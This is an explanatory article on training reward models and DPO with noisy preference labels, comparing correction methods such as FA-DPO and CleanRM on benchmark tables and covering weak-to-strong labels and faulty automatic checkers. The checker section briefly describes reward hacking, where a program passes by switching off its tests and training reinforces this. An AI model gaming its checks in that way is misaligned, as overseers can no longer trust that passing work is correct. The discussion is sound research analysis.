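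((1 − η)L − ηL′) / (1 − 2η).

This is Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased loss with equal flip rates, so it has no lower bound. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an η between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise, well below the 33% implied by Wu's agreement figure.

Xu and colleagues' own method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and applies forward correction. Their formulas show how strongly each loss pushes a pair towards its recorded order. The table uses a flip probability of 0.2 throughout.

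| Probability of the recorded choice | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Conservative DPO lowers the probability the model assigns to a label when it gets too high. Robust DPO keeps raising that probability even when it is close to 1, so over many epochs it should fit mislabelled pairs more strongly than ordinary DPO. FA-DPO gives little weight to a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. If its estimated flip probability for a pair is above 0.5, it trains the model towards the opposite order.

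The next table gives accuracy on new HH_Golden pairs in the same experiments.

| Pairs flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Robust DPO scored three to four points higher than ordinary DPO when 10% or 20% of the pairs were flipped, and about two points lower at 40%. The pattern was similar on UltraFeedback. These tests are unfair to robust DPO in one respect, because the method assumes random flips and these flips followed a rule.

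FA-DPO lost hardly any accuracy on HH_Golden. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of the pairs flipped, it reached 70.8%, compared with 51.9% for DPO. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B model, FA-DPO reached 78.9% and DPO reached 65.0%. However, FA-DPO estimated the flip probabilities from answer lengths, and length was one of the features that determined the flips. It might do much worse if the real mistakes depended on features it didn't use.

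FA-DPO also has to assume that the unusual labels are wrong. If people really do prefer the shorter of two very long answers, their labels could look just like ones that a flipping rule had reversed, and FA-DPO might reverse correct choices.

The evidence for label smoothing in reward models is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that smoothing or reversing labels works well if developers can accurately identify the noisy ones. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, smoothing all the labels in a 40,000-pair dataset barely changed accuracy, which was 68.5% with smoothing and 68.8% without it for one model, and 74.7% with smoothing and 74.5% without it for another.

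### A noise rate for each answer

CleanRM, published in October 2026, uses a small set of checked labels to estimate noise rates. It applies to single answers labelled good or bad, and works in four steps:

1. A small network estimates two probabilities for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer has the label "bad", and ν, the chance that a bad answer has the label "good".
2. Each recorded label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, becomes (label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a 1 becomes 1.5 and a 0 becomes −0.17. For a good answer, these average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1.
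3. The method matches the adjusted labels with checked labels on answers of similar meaning. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two sets, and trains the small network to reduce the cost.
4. The reward model trains with the unbiased loss, using each answer's own μ and ν.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM by flipping labels in three datasets, with flip rates that varied from answer to answer, and kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the original test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means always predicting the average would be better. SelectiveRM, the team's earlier method, needs no clean labels and leaves out answers whose labels differ from those of similar answers.

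| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased loss, one noise rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, separate noise rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets among the 21 noise-handling methods compared. On UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, going from one noise rate to separate rates helped more than going from none to one. This agrees with the FA-DPO results, although R² and accuracy on pairs are not directly comparable. In both studies, the researchers generated the label flips from features that their method could use, which probably makes separate noise rates look better than they would on real mistakes.

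The unbiased loss also did better than forward correction here, while forward correction usually did better in image classifiers. The likely reason is less memorization, since only a small network on top of a language model learned from the labels, and training stopped when validation results stopped improving.

Better reward models led to safer language models. With ordinary reward training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.665, 0.287 and 0.595 on three tests of how safely it responds to harmful requests. With CleanRM it scored 0.794, 0.515 and 0.750. All of these gains came from undoing flips that the researchers had added to the training labels. The researchers counted the original labels as correct, so the experiments do not measure how well CleanRM handles annotators' own mistakes.

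### Labels from weaker models

A related problem arises when a strong model learns from a weaker one. In 2023, Burns and others at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident predictions, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it could correct many of the weaker model's errors. The gains were much smaller when GPT-4 was trained to predict which chatbot answers people preferred.

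A weak model's mistakes follow patterns that a stronger model can learn. Burns and others found that the strong model's accuracy against the correct labels could rise and then fall before it had seen any example twice. Like the DPO models with content-dependent flips, the strong model was learning a faulty rule. The small addition models trained on wrong answers still computed the right ones internally, but we don't know whether a strong model that has learned to copy a weak one does too.

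### Faulty automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b. The average reward is then

a + (1 − a − b) × share of right answers.

If a wrong answer is rewarded with probability a = 0.1 and a right answer goes unrewarded with probability b = 0.2, a model that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.38, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.52. Random errors shrink the difference but do not change which model gets the higher reward, just as random flips do not change which classifier has the lowest error.

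Errors that the model can cause are more serious. If a program passes by switching off the tests, the model gets full reward, and training makes this behaviour more common. The share of wrong labels can therefore grow, unlike in a fixed dataset, because the model produces its own training examples. Reward models have the same weakness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, summaries improved with light optimization against the reward model but got worse with stronger optimization.

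A model's test scores can rise even when the checker that grades its answers during training does not work. In 2025, Shao and others trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from other families did not show similar gains, so the random rewards probably brought out skills that this model already had.
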